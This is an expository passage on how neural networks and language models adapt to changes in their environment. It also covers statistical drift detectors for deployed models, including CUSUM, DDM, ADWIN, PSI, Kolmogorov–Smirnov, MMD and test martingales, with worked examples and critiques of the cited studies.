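Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2016), in *Learning to Reinforcement Learn*, tested whether a network would acquire a learning rate that depends on volatility. They used a two-armed bandit, a repeated choice between two levers, where one lever paid out with probability p and the other with probability 1 − p. The value of p changed quickly in some episodes and slowly in others. The network had 48 LSTM units and received only its last action, the resulting reward and the time step, so it had to infer the volatility from its rewards.

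The trained network, with its weights frozen, lost less reward than three standard algorithms. The Rescorla–Wagner rule, a delta rule for rewards, had a fixed learning rate of 0.5, the best single value for this mix of episodes. The upper confidence bound method favours levers that have given high rewards or that it has rarely tried. Thompson sampling allowed for drifting probabilities but assumed the same volatility in every episode. None of the three could estimate the volatility, so the comparison shows that adapting to volatility reduces lost reward, but it doesn't show how close the network came to the best possible performance.

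Wang and colleagues had to infer a learning rate from the network's choices. They assumed that the network updated the value of each lever by a delta rule and usually chose the lever with the higher value. For each block of ten episodes with the same volatility, they found the learning rate that made the network's choices most probable. The fitted rates were higher in volatile blocks. Letting the rate differ between blocks explained the choices better than a single rate did, even after a penalty for the added flexibility. The same analysis correctly showed no benefit from a varying rate when applied to the fixed-rate learner.

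Allowing for occasional choices unrelated to the estimated values improved the fit further, which suggests that the network does not exactly follow a delta rule. The fitted learning rate summarises the network's behaviour and need not correspond to any quantity inside it.

Because the outer loop here rewards actions, it can also teach a network to gather information first. In another of these experiments, the network had eleven levers and five turns. One of the ten ordinary levers gave a reward of 5, and the others gave 1. The eleventh gave 0.55 on average, but the exact amount revealed which lever gave 5. A random ordinary lever would have given 1.4 on average, yet the trained network pulled the eleventh lever once and then received 5 on every remaining turn. Unlike Adams and MacKay's algorithm, which has no rule for choosing actions, this network learned one that included checking the eleventh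 lever, because checking earned more reward in training.

### A theory of the prefrontal cortex

Wang, Kurth-Nelson and Botvinick (2018) turned the same idea into a theory of the prefrontal cortex, a region at the front of the brain involved in planning and choice. They propose that dopamine slowly adjusts the connections of this region and the deeper structures linked to it over many tasks, and that the activity of the resulting network then carries out fast learning within each task. Jensen (2023), in *An introduction to reinforcement learning for neuroscience*, counts this model among the methods that have strongly influenced the field.

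In one simulation, Wang and colleagues reproduced an experiment by Behrens and colleagues in which people chose between two options whose odds stayed stable in one period and reversed repeatedly in another. People learned faster in the volatile period, and activity in part of the cingulate cortex followed the estimated volatility. Wang and colleagues trained their network on 40,000 episodes of shifting volatility, froze its weights, and then fitted learning rates to its choices in a sliding window of ten trials. Like people, the network learned faster in volatile periods.

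About 37 percent of the network's units tracked the volatility. When the researchers suppressed the two units most closely tied to it, the network learned more slowly in the volatile period. The outer loop had used a learning rate of 0.00005, far lower than the rates fitted to the network's choices, so the fast rule the network learned was very different from the slow one that had produced it.

Earlier theories held that a dedicated mechanism adjusts learning rates, but in this simulation the adjustment emerges from general training. Noradrenaline could still play a role by interrupting or resetting a network that dopamine has trained. The simulation reproduces the broad pattern in people's behaviour, but this shows only that the theory could be right. The network's units also tracked how changeable a whole period was, which is volatility rather than unexpected uncertainty.

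### Which features a network needs

The learning rate is easier to measure in a network that outputs predictions, as in the experiments of Foucault, Meyniel and Ostojic (2021), in *Gated recurrence enables simple and accurate sequence prediction*:

effective learning rate = (new prediction − old prediction) / (observation − old prediction)

If a network assigns a 30 percent probability to a 1, receives a 1 and raises the probability to 44 percent, its effective learning rate is 0.14 / 0.70, or 0.2.

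Foucault and colleagues trained small networks to predict sequences of 0s and 1s in which the probability of a 1 jumped to a new value at random moments. On a scale where chance is 0 percent and exact Bayesian inference is 100 percent, networks with 11 gated units scored 99 percent. A delta rule with a fixed learning rate fell short of exact inference by about ten times as much. After a change point, the networks' effective learning rate peaked at the same time as that of exact inference and reached almost the same height.

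The researchers then removed one feature at a time. They also tested a harder task, in which each symbol's probability depended on the previous symbol, so two probabilities changed independently.

| Feature removed | Loss with one changing probability (percentage points) | Loss with two changing probabilities (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Gating | 5.5 | 11.2 |
| Connections between different units | 2.9 | 18.5 |
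| Training of the recurrent connections | 11.0 | 29.9 |

Gating reduces the number of units a network needs but isn't strictly necessary. Foucault and colleagues estimate that a network without it would need more than 10,000 units to match 11 gated ones. This agrees with Wang and colleagues (2018), who attribute the effect to recurrence and not to any particular kind of gate.

The gated networks also tracked the precision of their estimates, although training had rewarded only accurate predictions. The precision that the researchers read out from a network's activity correlated at 0.82 with the optimal value. To test whether the network used it, they altered the activity to change the precision without changing the current prediction. Lowering the precision raised the learning rate at the next step, but only in networks with all three features. Training had thus produced something like the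 relative uncertainty that Nassar and colleagues had built into their rule by hand.

The gated networks also learned that changes can coincide. When the two probabilities had always changed at the same moment in training, evidence of a change in one made these networks revise their prediction about the other, even without new observations of it. An agent that worked this way might doubt a courier's address records after the courier's tracking codes changed.

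### Language models and a change within the prompt

A language model also adapts without changing its weights. Its predictions depend on everything in the prompt so far, so it can pick up a pattern from examples, which is called in-context learning. In *The Shape of Beliefs*, Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when the pattern changes partway through. They gave Llama-3.2-1B, a small language model, a series of whole numbers with a mean of 300 and a standard deviation of 100. After 1,000 numbers, the mean jumped to 700. At each step, they recorded the probability the model gave to each number from 0 to 999, which showed the mean and spread of its prediction.

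After the mean switched from 300 to 700, the model's predicted mean soon reached 700. The predicted spread widened and took about 300 tokens, the units of text that the model reads, to return to its true value. For a normal distribution, each doubling of the standard deviation adds one bit of entropy, a measure of uncertainty. The model's internal activity likewise moved from the region corresponding to a mean of 300, through states of high uncertainty, to the region for 700.

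This temporary rise in entropy resembles the rise in relative uncertainty that follows a change point in Nassar and colleagues' rule. The rise in entropy outlasted the shift in the mean, so it probably reflects uncertainty about the new regime more than doubt about which regime is in effect.

Sarfati and colleagues compared the language model with an "ideal observer" that assumes the numbers never change their distribution. After 300 numbers from the new regime, this observer would still predict a mean of about 392, because it averages them with the first 1,000. The model adapted far faster. But this observer is ideal only for a series without change points, so a change-point algorithm would be a fairer comparison. The model's speed may come from its training text, where subject and style often change abruptly.

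The model's transitions also became quicker and more direct over the course of a series that alternated between the two means every 1,000 numbers. It may have learned that the mean was likely to change, or it may only have recognised a mean it had seen before. Switching to a new mean each time would help separate these explanations.

*LLM Agents Display Human Biases but Exhibit Distinct Learning Patterns* (Horowitz and Plonsky, 2025) gave a less favorable picture of language models. In the experiment, GPT-4o mini, Gemini-1.5 Flash and 110 people chose between two options 100 times, with feedback on both options after each choice. In one game, the first option always gave 0 points, while the second lost 1 point 90 percent of the time and otherwise won 10. People who had just won 10 points switched away from the second option on their next choice 67 percent of the time, compared with 48 percent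 after losing 1, so surprise made them more likely to switch even when the outcome was good.

Neither model showed this tendency. A learner with a fixed learning rate of 1 would always choose the option that paid more in the previous round. Averaged over four games, the models made that choice 78 to 91 percent of the time, depending on the model and on how the prompt presented past results, while people made it 67 percent of the time.

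The odds in these games never changed, so there was no good reason to switch after a rare win of 10, and the results don't show how well the models would have detected a real change. Horowitz and Plonsky suggest that language models may not be surprised because they have no expectations about outcomes. The number experiment counts against this as a general explanation, since Llama's predictions had a measurable mean and spread. Both models Horowitz and Plonsky tested date from 2024 and are now several generations old, so the finding may not describe current models.

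### Changes unlike those in training

The main weakness of a learned rule is that it reflects the changes in the network's training environment. Foucault and colleagues found that networks trained in more changeable environments made larger updates when tested. Larger updates are appropriate if the test environment is equally changeable. If it isn't, the mismatch presumably does the same harm as a wrong hazard rate in Adams and MacKay's algorithm. An engineer can correct a hazard rate by changing one number, but correcting a trained network may require new training because the equivalent assumption is spread across its weights.

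Training on a range of volatilities reduces the problem, because the network can then estimate the volatility during the task. In the 2018 simulation by Wang and colleagues, the odds reversed during training with a probability of either 0 or 0.2 per trial. The volatile part of the test had one reversal every 25 trials, a rate of 0.04, and noisier odds than the volatile training periods. The network still adjusted its learning rate sensibly. But 0.04 lies between the two training rates, so the result is only weak evidence of how the network would perform at rates far outside that range.

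A mismatch between the structure of the training and test tasks can do more harm. In the 2016 experiments, Wang and colleagues trained some networks on bandits in which one lever's payout probability always determined the other's. These networks did worse when the two levers were independent. Foucault and colleagues' networks did much worse on sequences with two changing probabilities if they had trained on only one. But networks trained on probabilities that changed together predicted almost as well when the changes were independent, and vice versa. An oddball could be a harmful mismatch for a network trained only on lasting changes, since it would not have learned to discount a single extreme observation.

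Letting the weights keep changing during use avoids some of these limits. Disco103, a learning rule found by an automated search across many environments, updates an agent's weights and carries a recurrent state, a running record of how learning has gone so far. In *Self-Discovering RL in the Era of Experience*, Luo (2026) tested it under sudden switches, including one that reversed the controls of Catch, a simple game, partway through training.

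Disco103's apparent advantage over DQN after the switch depended on how much experience from the old regime DQN was still using, so it was not evidence of a better response to change. DQN is an older, hand-designed method that learns from a store of past experience. In the first comparison, Disco103 led by 0.516 on a summary of performance over the whole period after the switch. DQN led by 0.090 when Luo gave both methods stores of the same size, and by 0.315 when the store was emptied at the switch. Discarding outdated data, as Alami and colleagues' detector does after an alarm, can matter more than the learning rule.

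In a different test, Luo reversed what the agent observed. Disco103's final score was 0.992, where 1 is the best possible, and 1.000 when its recurrent state was frozen. Its recovery therefore didn't depend on further changes in that state, because the agent's weights were still being updated.

Information carried over from earlier training did the most damage when the system could not revise it. Luo started new agents with the recurrent state of an agent whose rewards had been a million times larger. The new agents scored 0.53 if the state could keep changing, but only 0.02 if it was reset to the borrowed values after every update. When the state came from an agent whose rewards had been the same size, they scored about 0.9 in both cases.

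## Drift detectors for deployed models

Many deployed models cannot adapt in any of these ways. A typical credit-scoring model keeps fixed weights and treats each case separately, so a thousand mistakes in a row would not change the confidence of its predictions. Engineers therefore run a drift detector alongside the model, a separate program that monitors the data or the errors and raises an alarm when they change.

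Some detectors monitor the model's errors, and others monitor its inputs, outputs or confidence. According to the literature review *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (2025), error-based detectors measure a loss of performance directly but need labels (the correct answers), while detectors that compare distributions need no labels but may find changes that don't affect performance.

### Adding up the evidence from errors

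Suppose a model predicts whether each parcel will arrive on time, and the courier's records supply the correct answer a day later. The model has been wrong 5 percent of the time, and its operators want to know quickly if that rises to 15 percent. One method is CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, which *Beyond boundaries* (2024) traces to a 1954 paper by Page. It keeps a running score:

new score = max(0, old score + ln(P_new / P_old))

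P_new is the probability of the latest result at the higher error rate, and P_old is its probability at the old rate. An error is three times as probable at 15 percent as at 5 percent, so it adds ln 3, or 1.10. A correct prediction is slightly less probable at the higher rate (0.85 against 0.95), so it subtracts 0.11. The score resets to zero instead of going negative. Otherwise a long run of mostly correct predictions would build up a large negative score, and new errors would have to cancel it before they could raise an alarm.

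At the old rate, an average of 19 correct predictions accompany each error, and ten are enough to cancel it, so the score keeps returning to zero. At 15 percent, fewer than six correct predictions accompany each error, and the score rises by about 0.07 per prediction. With an alarm threshold of 4, the detection delay is about 4 / 0.07 = 57 predictions. *Quickest Change Detection* (2012) shows that this division becomes accurate only for high thresholds, so 57 is a rough estimate.

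A higher threshold reduces false alarms but lengthens the delay. *FAST* (2026), which still uses Page's formula, sets the threshold at ln γ to guarantee an average of at least γ observations before a false alarm. For γ = 1,000, the threshold is 6.9, which lengthens the delay in the parcel example to about 98 predictions.

If the observations are independent and both error rates are known, CUSUM has the shortest possible worst-case average delay for a given limit on false alarms. But operators rarely know the new rate in advance. With the scores above, the running total rises on average only if the true error rate exceeds about 9 percent. If the error rate rose from 5 to 8 percent, CUSUM could take a very long time to raise an alarm.

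*Quickest Change Detection* also describes a Bayesian alternative to CUSUM, the Shiryaev test. Unlike CUSUM, it assumes a hazard rate, and it raises an alarm once the probability that a change has occurred passes a threshold. The threshold depends on the penalty for a false alarm relative to the penalty for each further observation of delay. The test thus provides a Bayesian decision rule, which Adams and MacKay's algorithm lacks, but the rule determines only when to raise an alarm.

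### A warning level and a drift level

The Drift Detection Method, or DDM, does not need to know the new error rate. Gama, Medas and colleagues, in *Learning with Drift Detection*, start from the expectation that a learning model's error rate will fall or stay level while the regime lasts. After i cases, DDM calculates the error rate so far, p, and its standard deviation, s, which measures how much p would vary by chance:

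s = √(p(1 − p) / i)

It remembers the values of p and s from the moment when their sum was lowest, p_min and s_min, and compares later values with them:

warning level: p + s ≥ p_min + 2 × s_min

drift level: p + s ≥ p_min + 3 × s_min

At the warning level, DDM starts to store new cases. If p + s then reaches the drift level, DDM signals a new regime and trains a new model on only the stored cases. If the error rate falls back first, it treats the warning as a false alarm and keeps the old model. In scikit-multiflow's implementation, *skmultiflow.drift_detection.DDM*, the detector waits for 30 cases before it can report a change, because each early case has so much weight.

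With 5 percent errors over 1,000 parcels, s_min is 0.69 percentage points, so the warning level is about 6.4 percent and the drift level about 7.1 percent. If the error rate then jumps to 15 percent and the errors arrive evenly, DDM reaches the warning level after about 72 parcels and the drift level after about 156. The new model would therefore train on about 85 parcels, which may be enough for a small decision tree but not for a large neural network.

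DDM detects drift more slowly the longer a model has done well, because p averages over every case since the last reset. If the same jump came after 10,000 parcels instead of 1,000, DDM would take about 450 parcels to reach the drift level.

Gama and colleagues tested DDM on artificial data in which the correct answers changed abruptly. In one series, the answers reversed after 1,000 cases. A neural network that kept learning from all the data ended with an error rate of 49 percent, about as bad as guessing, while one that DDM restarted ended at 2 percent. A perceptron, a much simpler model, improved only from 13 to 12 percent. On records from an Australian electricity market, a decision tree trained on the cases DDM selected had an error rate of 10.4 percent when predicting price movements on the final day, against 18.7 percent for one trained on all the data. An exhaustive search that used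 the test answers to find the best starting date for the training data did no better than DDM.

### A window that shortens after a change

ADWIN, short for adaptive windowing, avoids DDM's dependence on the whole past record. Albert Bifet and Ricard Gavaldà published it in 2007. It keeps a window of recent results, with 1 for an error and 0 for a correct prediction. After each result, it considers every way of splitting the window into an older part with n₀ results and a newer part with n₁. It infers a change if, for any split, the averages of the two parts differ by at least ε:

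ε = √(ln(4n / δ) / (2m)), where n = n₀ + n₁ and m = n₀n₁ / n

Here δ is the highest acceptable probability of a false alarm at each step. The window size n appears inside the logarithm because testing more splits makes it more likely that one will show a difference by chance. When a split passes the test, ADWIN drops the oldest results until no remaining split does. To save time and memory, it stores summaries of blocks of results and tests only the splits between blocks.

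This test is very conservative when errors are rare. With 1,000 results at 5 percent errors, then a jump to 15 percent and δ at 1 percent, it would need about 2,400 new results. Bifet and Gavaldà therefore also give a more sensitive version, which uses the variance of the results in the window, v:

ε = √(2v × ln(2n / δ) / m) + 2 × ln(2n / δ) / (3m)

This version needs about 520 results. The delays of 57, 156 and 520 do not rank the three methods fairly, because the methods allow different numbers of false alarms and CUSUM was given both error rates in advance.

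ADWIN also speeds up learning when it shrinks its window. Each result in a window of n results counts for 1/n of the average, so when the window shrinks from about 1,500 results to 500, the weight of each result triples. The window length plays a similar role to the run length in Adams and MacKay's algorithm, but ADWIN keeps only one length at a time.

### When the correct answers arrive late

The correct answer for the parcel model arrives after a day, but for many models it takes far longer. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (Solozobov, 2026) puts the delay at 30 to 180 days for fraud detection and 12 to 36 months for consumer loans. However few observations it needed, an error-based detector at a lender would still be measuring errors on loans made a year or more ago.

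An earlier outcome can sometimes stand in for the correct answer. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) gives the example of using hospital readmission within 30 days in place of an outcome at 90 days. The substitute helps only while it stays closely related to the later outcome, and that relationship can also drift.

The alternative is to monitor data that are available immediately. Most such methods are two-sample tests, which compare a sample of old data with one of new data and estimate whether both could have come from the same distribution.

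### Four ways to compare old data with new

Banks commonly use the population stability index, or PSI. It divides a variable into groups and compares each group's share of the old and new data:

PSI = sum over all groups of (new share − old share) × ln(new share / old share)

Suppose 20 percent of a lender's applicants used to be under 30, 50 percent were between 30 and 50, and 30 percent were older. The shares are now 35, 45 and 20 percent. The three groups contribute 0.084, 0.005 and 0.041 to the population stability index (PSI), for a total of 0.13. By a common rule of thumb, a PSI below 0.1 means no substantial change and 0.25 or more means a substantial one, so this counts as a small change.

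du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues (2023), in *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures*, point out that the rule ignores both the sample size and the number of groups, although each affects how large the PSI will be by chance. The index also becomes infinite if a group is empty in one of the samples. *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Credit Risk Modeling* (2025) derives a standard error for the PSI, which lets a bank use a proper statistical test instead of a fixed cut-off.

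The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test needs no groups. For every value x, it calculates the share of each sample that lies at or below x, F_old(x) and F_new(x), and takes the largest difference:

D = maximum over x of |F_old(x) − F_new(x)|

If 40 percent of old applicants and 55 percent of new ones have credit scores of 600 or less, and the gap is no wider at any other score, D is 0.15. Whether that is significant depends on the sample sizes. With very large samples, the test detects trivial differences, as du Pisanie and colleagues show with a customer base that goes from 50 to 50.5 percent male. The test also needs ordered values, so it does not suit a variable such as whether someone applied online, by phone or at a branch.

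Testing each variable separately can miss a change in how variables relate. The ages and incomes of applicants might each keep the same distribution while high incomes shift from older applicants to younger ones. Maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD, can detect this because it compares whole cases. It uses a similarity score that is 1 for identical cases and approaches 0 for very different ones:

similarity(a, b) = exp(−(distance between a and b)² / (2σ²))

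MMD² = average similarity among old cases + average similarity among new cases − 2 × average similarity between old and new cases

The setting σ determines how quickly similarity falls with distance. If the average similarity is 0.6 within each sample but only 0.45 between them, MMD² is 0.6 + 0.6 − 2 × 0.45, or 0.3. If both samples come from the same distribution, MMD² should be close to zero. To see how large it could be by chance, an analyst can shuffle the old and new cases together many times and recalculate MMD² each time.

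Comparing every case with every other takes a lot of computation. *Flexible and Efficient Drift Detection without Labels* (Tan, Shih and colleagues, 2025) reduces this by splitting the data into batches. With 5,000 cases in each sample, comparing every old case with every new one takes 25 million similarity scores. Splitting each sample into 50 batches of 100 and comparing each old batch with one new batch takes 500,000. The method also measures how much batches of old data differ from each other, and reports drift if the new batches differ from the old ones by a significantly different amount.

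A fourth approach is to train a classifier to tell old cases from new ones. *Failing Loudly* (2018) evaluates this approach along with several others. The analyst marks each case as old or new, trains the classifier on part of the data and tests it on the rest. With equal numbers of each, a classifier that has found no difference will be right about half the time. If it gets 56 percent of 1,000 test cases right, that is almost four standard deviations above chance and strong evidence of a change. The analyst can also examine which variables the classifier relies on to help identify what has changed.

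All four methods can also monitor a model's outputs. *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (2018) monitors outputs because an input may have thousands of dimensions, which makes two-sample tests much less sensitive, while a prediction may have only one. The method suits cases where some answers become more common but examples of each answer look the same as before, as when a disease spreads but its symptoms do not change. Other detectors track the model's confidence, which may drop when unfamiliar inputs arrive, but they fail if the model is confidently wrong.

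### How input monitors miss concept drift

A label-free monitor can miss concept drift even when all of the model's answers have become wrong. This could happen with the artificial series on which Gama and colleagues' neural network did so badly. Each case is a point in a square, and the correct answer depends on whether the point lies below a curve. After the change, the points have the same distribution as before, but the correct answers are reversed. A fixed model that had learned the first rule perfectly would then get every case wrong. The distributions of its outputs and confidence would still be the same, because a fixed model calculates both from the inputs.

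Yu and Dayan's arrow task has the same structure, so a monitor that tracked only the arrows would never detect that a different colour had become predictive.

Solozobov demonstrated the problem on 1.37 million loans from an American lender. He trained a simple model on loans from 2008 and used four monitors to compare each later year with 2008. In some versions of the data he added noise to applicants' details, and in others he switched the recorded outcome of some loans between repaid and defaulted. The table shows the readings for 2013.

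| Version of the 2013 data | PSI of the inputs | PSI of the model's scores | Uncertainty of predictions (entropy) | Change in confidence (Kolmogorov–Smirnov) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.890 | 1.029 | 0.765 | 0.406 |
| Noise added to inputs | 1.944 | 1.211 | 0.736 | 0.380 |
| Noise added and 20% of outcomes switched | 1.944 | 1.211 | 0.736 | 0.380 |
| Only outcomes switched, 25% of loans | 1.890 | 1.029 | 0.765 | 0.406 |

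Switching a quarter of the outcomes did not change any monitor's reading in any year. This was inevitable because none of the monitors used the outcomes, so the experiment illustrates a logical limit and reveals nothing new about loans. The monitors would have reported a large change in 2013 either way, because borrowers had changed so much since 2008.

Concept drift and covariate shift often occur together, so a label-free monitor may still detect concept drift indirectly. This is harder with fraud because, as *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) explains, fraudsters may deliberately keep their transactions similar to legitimate ones while changing their methods.

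Solozobov suggests that disagreement between several models could reveal concept drift that does not show in the inputs. But if the models are all fixed, their disagreement also depends only on the inputs, so it cannot reveal such drift either. At least one model would have to learn from recent correct answers. Solozobov also recommends regularly obtaining correct answers for a sample of cases, which is a more direct remedy.

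### What follows an alarm

The usual response to an alarm is to change the model. DDM trains a new one on recent cases, and ADWIN discards old results. In *Label-Free Concept Drift Assessment for Reliable AI in Emerging Wireless Applications* (2025), the detector signals a separate program, which redeploys the model if necessary. Banks tend to involve people. According to du Pisanie and colleagues, a bank may rebuild or withdraw a scoring model if the population is unstable, but it must first investigate why the data changed, because the test does not show the cause.

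When a label-free monitor raises the alarm, retraining may have to wait for months because it requires correct answers from the new regime. Solozobov's system therefore recommends other responses, depending on how severe the alarm is and what kind of decision the model makes. Operators can send more cases to human reviewers, switch to a more conservative policy, refer the model to a committee or return to an earlier version. The first two are cautious actions because they limit the harm from a bad model even if nobody yet knows what has changed. A later section covers whether an AI agent could respond this way.

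### Warnings and vigilance

DDM's warning level resembles heightened vigilance. It begins while the evidence is still weak, and DDM then stores cases in preparation for a possible new regime. The warning ends if the errors subside. *A new look at warning and action lines of surveillance schemes* (1992) describes an even closer parallel, in which a CUSUM alarm triggers data collection as fast as possible until the alarm subsides or someone stops the process. An animal might similarly stop and look around after an unexpected noise.

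But during a DDM warning, the old model keeps making the same predictions with the same confidence, whereas the learner in Yu and Dayan's model relies less on its cue as its doubt grows, well before it infers a switch. Most drift detectors run outside the model, so they are easy to attach to almost any system but don't affect its decisions unless engineers connect the two. This is true even of a detector designed for learning agents. Saberi Khomami and Vassileva (2026), in *Online Change-point Detection for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, monitor the rewards of two cooperating agents with a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test and leave the agents' learning algorithm unchanged.

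*Hoeffding adaptive trees for multi-label classification on data streams* (2024) is an exception because it builds the detectors into the model, a decision tree that sorts each case through a series of questions. An ADWIN detector at each branching point monitors the errors there, and a warning makes the tree grow an alternative branch from new data. The alternative replaces the old branch only if it proves significantly more accurate, and the tree removes the alternative if the change reverses. Detection therefore changes only the part of the model that has become unreliable, but the old branch keeps making decisions while the alternative grows.

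The error-based detectors also depend on expected uncertainty, as the neural models do. CUSUM with a threshold of 4 would need about 177 observations to detect a rise in the error rate from 30 to 40 percent, three times as many as for a rise from 5 to 15 percent. DDM's drift level is 4.3 percentage points above a 30 percent error rate measured over 1,000 cases, compared with 2.1 points above a 5 percent rate.

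These detectors are better than the pupil response at ignoring oddballs because they count errors without regard to their size. In the parcel example, one error adds only 1.10 to the CUSUM score however bizarre the case was, so it takes at least four errors to reach the threshold. A cluster of errors can still trigger an alarm. If a storm delayed forty parcels in one afternoon, CUSUM would raise an alarm even though deliveries returned to normal the next day.

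## False alarms, late alarms and harmless changes

In the parcel example, CUSUM with an alarm threshold of 4 takes about 57 predictions to detect a rise in the error rate from 5 to 15 percent. A threshold this low can also trigger a false alarm when several errors occur close together by chance. The formula in *Change Detection with the Kernel Cumulative Sum Algorithm* (2019) guarantees only an average of at least about 55 observations before a false alarm. If the model handles a hundred parcels a day, its operators could face almost two false alarms a day.

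### What fewer false alarms cost

A threshold of 7 guarantees an average of about 1,100 observations, or eleven days of parcels, between false alarms, but lengthens the delay to about 100 predictions. To guarantee an average of a year between false alarms, the operators would need a threshold of about 10.5, and the delay would be about 150 predictions. False alarms become exponentially rarer as the threshold rises, but the delay grows only in proportion to it.

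Xie, Zou and colleagues (2021), in *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection*, give the general relation:

average delay ≈ ln(average time to a false alarm) / KL(new distribution, old distribution)

KL, the divergence that also appeared in Alami and colleagues' limit, is here the average evidence that each observation provides after the change. In the parcel example it is about 0.07. If the error rate rose only from 5 to 8 percent, it would be about 0.008, and even a CUSUM designed for that smaller rise would need about 870 predictions to reach a threshold of 7.

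This is also the shortest possible delay when false alarms are rare, again assuming that the observations are independent and the distributions before and after the change are known.

Without that knowledge, the delay can be many times longer. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (Itkin, 2026) applied the formula to language models that begin to make things up partway through an answer. Each token came with 33 measurements, which Itkin estimated to supply 3.5 units of evidence in total. With one false alarm per 100 tokens on average, the shortest possible delay would be ln(100) / 3.5, or 1.3 tokens. The best detector, a recurrent network, caught fewer than a third of the hallucinations and took 11 to 13 tokens to detect those. Counting the misses, the delay was 56 to 66 tokens. Hallucinated passages lasted about 11 tokens on average, so even a successful alarm often came after the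 passage had ended.

Itkin attributes most of the gap to the network's score, which captured less than a quarter of the evidence in the measurements. The figure of 1.3 tokens is uncertain because the estimate of 3.5 assumes that the measurements are normally distributed, and a CUSUM built on the same assumption performed badly.

### Repeating a test

An answer in Itkin's data has about 120 tokens. At a rate of one false alarm per 100 tokens, about 70 percent of entirely correct answers would trigger at least one, if false alarms were independent.

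The same problem arises with any test that operators repeat. A test at the 5 percent level has a 5 percent chance of a false alarm when nothing has changed. The chance of at least one false alarm in 50 independent tests is 1 − 0.95^50, or 92 percent. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5 percent by the number of tests, so each of the 50 tests uses a level of 0.1 percent. This keeps the overall chance of a false alarm below 5 percent, but it makes each test less sensitive. The operators must also know in advance how many tests they will run.

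Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf*, ran five detectors through simulated 30-day cycles, using census data with 14 variables per person. Four of the detectors use the methods described in the previous section, and the fifth, least-squares density difference, directly estimates the difference between the old and new distributions. Singh counted false alarms by drawing each day's batch from the same data as the reference sample, and measured detection by gradually raising the ages in the batches by up to 5, 10, 15 or 20 years.

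| Detector | Days with a false alarm, out of 30 (batches of 50) | Days with a false alarm, out of 30 (batches of 200) | Drift days with an alarm, ages up by 5 years | Drift days with an alarm, ages up by 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Population stability index | 30.0 | 1.6 | 40% | 84% |
| Kolmogorov–Smirnov | 0.4 | 0.2 | 30% | 90% |
| Least-squares density difference | 0.6 | 0.2 | 8% | 74% |
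| Maximum mean discrepancy | 0.4 | 0.0 | 0% | 0% |
| Classifier | 3.0 | 0.4 | 0% | 46% |

The population stability index (PSI) raised a false alarm every day with batches of 50 people and none with batches of 300 or more. Chance alone explains this, because the PSI of an unchanged variable with ten groups averages roughly 9 divided by the batch size, which is 0.18 for 50 people and 0.045 for 200. Singh's alarm threshold was 0.2, so with small batches at least one of the 14 variables would nearly always exceed it.

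Maximum mean discrepancy never detected the change in age. But Singh used default settings and changed only one variable, which favours detectors that test each variable separately. A change in how the variables relate might have reversed the ranking.

Singh concludes that the Bonferroni correction greatly reduced false alarms, but the study's full results show the same counts with and without it. The study also set the corrected level at 0.007, when it should have been 0.05 / 14, or about 0.0036. If the uncorrected Kolmogorov–Smirnov test had applied the 5 percent level to 14 independent variables, it would have raised false alarms on about half the days. It raised them on fewer than one day in 30, so the "uncorrected" version may already have included a correction. The study therefore provides no evidence about what the correction achieves, although its results on batch size are useful.

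### Which alarms count

Comparing detectors also requires rules for deciding which alarms are false. Suppose a detector raises three alarms in the hour after a change. A benchmark could count one as a success and the other two as either false alarms or harmless repeats.

Iovine, Ziffer and Della Valle (2026), in *Yet Another Concept Drift Benchmark?*, set a window after each known change. The first alarm within the window is a true detection, later ones in the same window are repeats that do not affect the score, and any alarm outside a window is false. The overall score is:

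score = share of changes detected × (1 − share of false alarms) × (1 − average delay / window length)

The share of false alarms excludes repeated alarms. If a detector finds eight of ten changes, raises two false alarms and uses a quarter of the window on average, its score is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.75, or 0.48.

The performance of error-based detectors also depends on the model whose errors they monitor. In a preliminary comparison of three detectors on one data stream, Iovine and colleagues used an older score that rewards rare false alarms and fast detection. DDM came first with 29.6 when the model was a naive Bayes classifier, but last with 1.1 when it was a decision tree. CUSUM scored 14.2 with naive Bayes and 40.4 with the decision tree. For the main benchmark, they therefore used one simple model in nine configurations and tested ten detectors on 16 data sets.

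No detector was best on every measure. ADWIN found the largest share of changes and was among the fastest, but it was also among the most prone to false alarms. DDM and Page–Hinkley, a relative of CUSUM, raised few false alarms but reacted slowly. DDM's results varied a lot with the model's configuration. Most detectors did worse on gradual changes than on abrupt ones.

Iovine and colleagues left every detector at its default settings, so part of the ranking may reflect where each detector's designers happened to set the threshold. The score also doesn't account for how serious an error is. A hospital and a film-recommendation service would presumably choose different detectors from the same results.

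### Betting that something has changed

CUSUM's guarantee concerns the average time to a false alarm, so a CUSUM that runs long enough will certainly raise one. A test martingale gives a stronger guarantee by limiting the probability of ever raising a false alarm, however often the operators check it.

The method treats evidence as the winnings of a gambler who starts with a wealth of 1 and bets that something has changed. A monitor first measures how strange each new case is, for example by the size of the model's error. It then calculates p, the share of cases, including the new one, that are at least as strange. If nothing has changed, p is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. Prinster, Han and colleagues (2025), in *WATCH*, update the wealth as follows:

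new wealth = old wealth × (1 + ε(p − 0.5))

Setting ε to −1 is a bet on strange cases. A p of 0.1 then multiplies the wealth by 1.4, and a p of 0.9 by 0.6. Until something changes, the multiplier averages 1, so the wealth is not expected to grow or shrink. If a change makes p about 0.1 for every case, the wealth grows about a hundredfold in 14 cases.

A gambler who starts with 1 in a fair game has at most a 1 percent chance of ever reaching 100. If more than one gambler in a hundred reached 100 and stopped there, the average wealth of all the gamblers would exceed 1, but in a fair game it stays at 1. A detector that raises an alarm at a wealth of 100 therefore has at most a 1 percent chance of ever raising a false one. *When Your Model Stops Working* (2026) gives the general rule that a threshold of 1/α keeps the probability of a false alarm at or below α. The rule holds for any multipliers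 that average at most 1 while nothing has changed.

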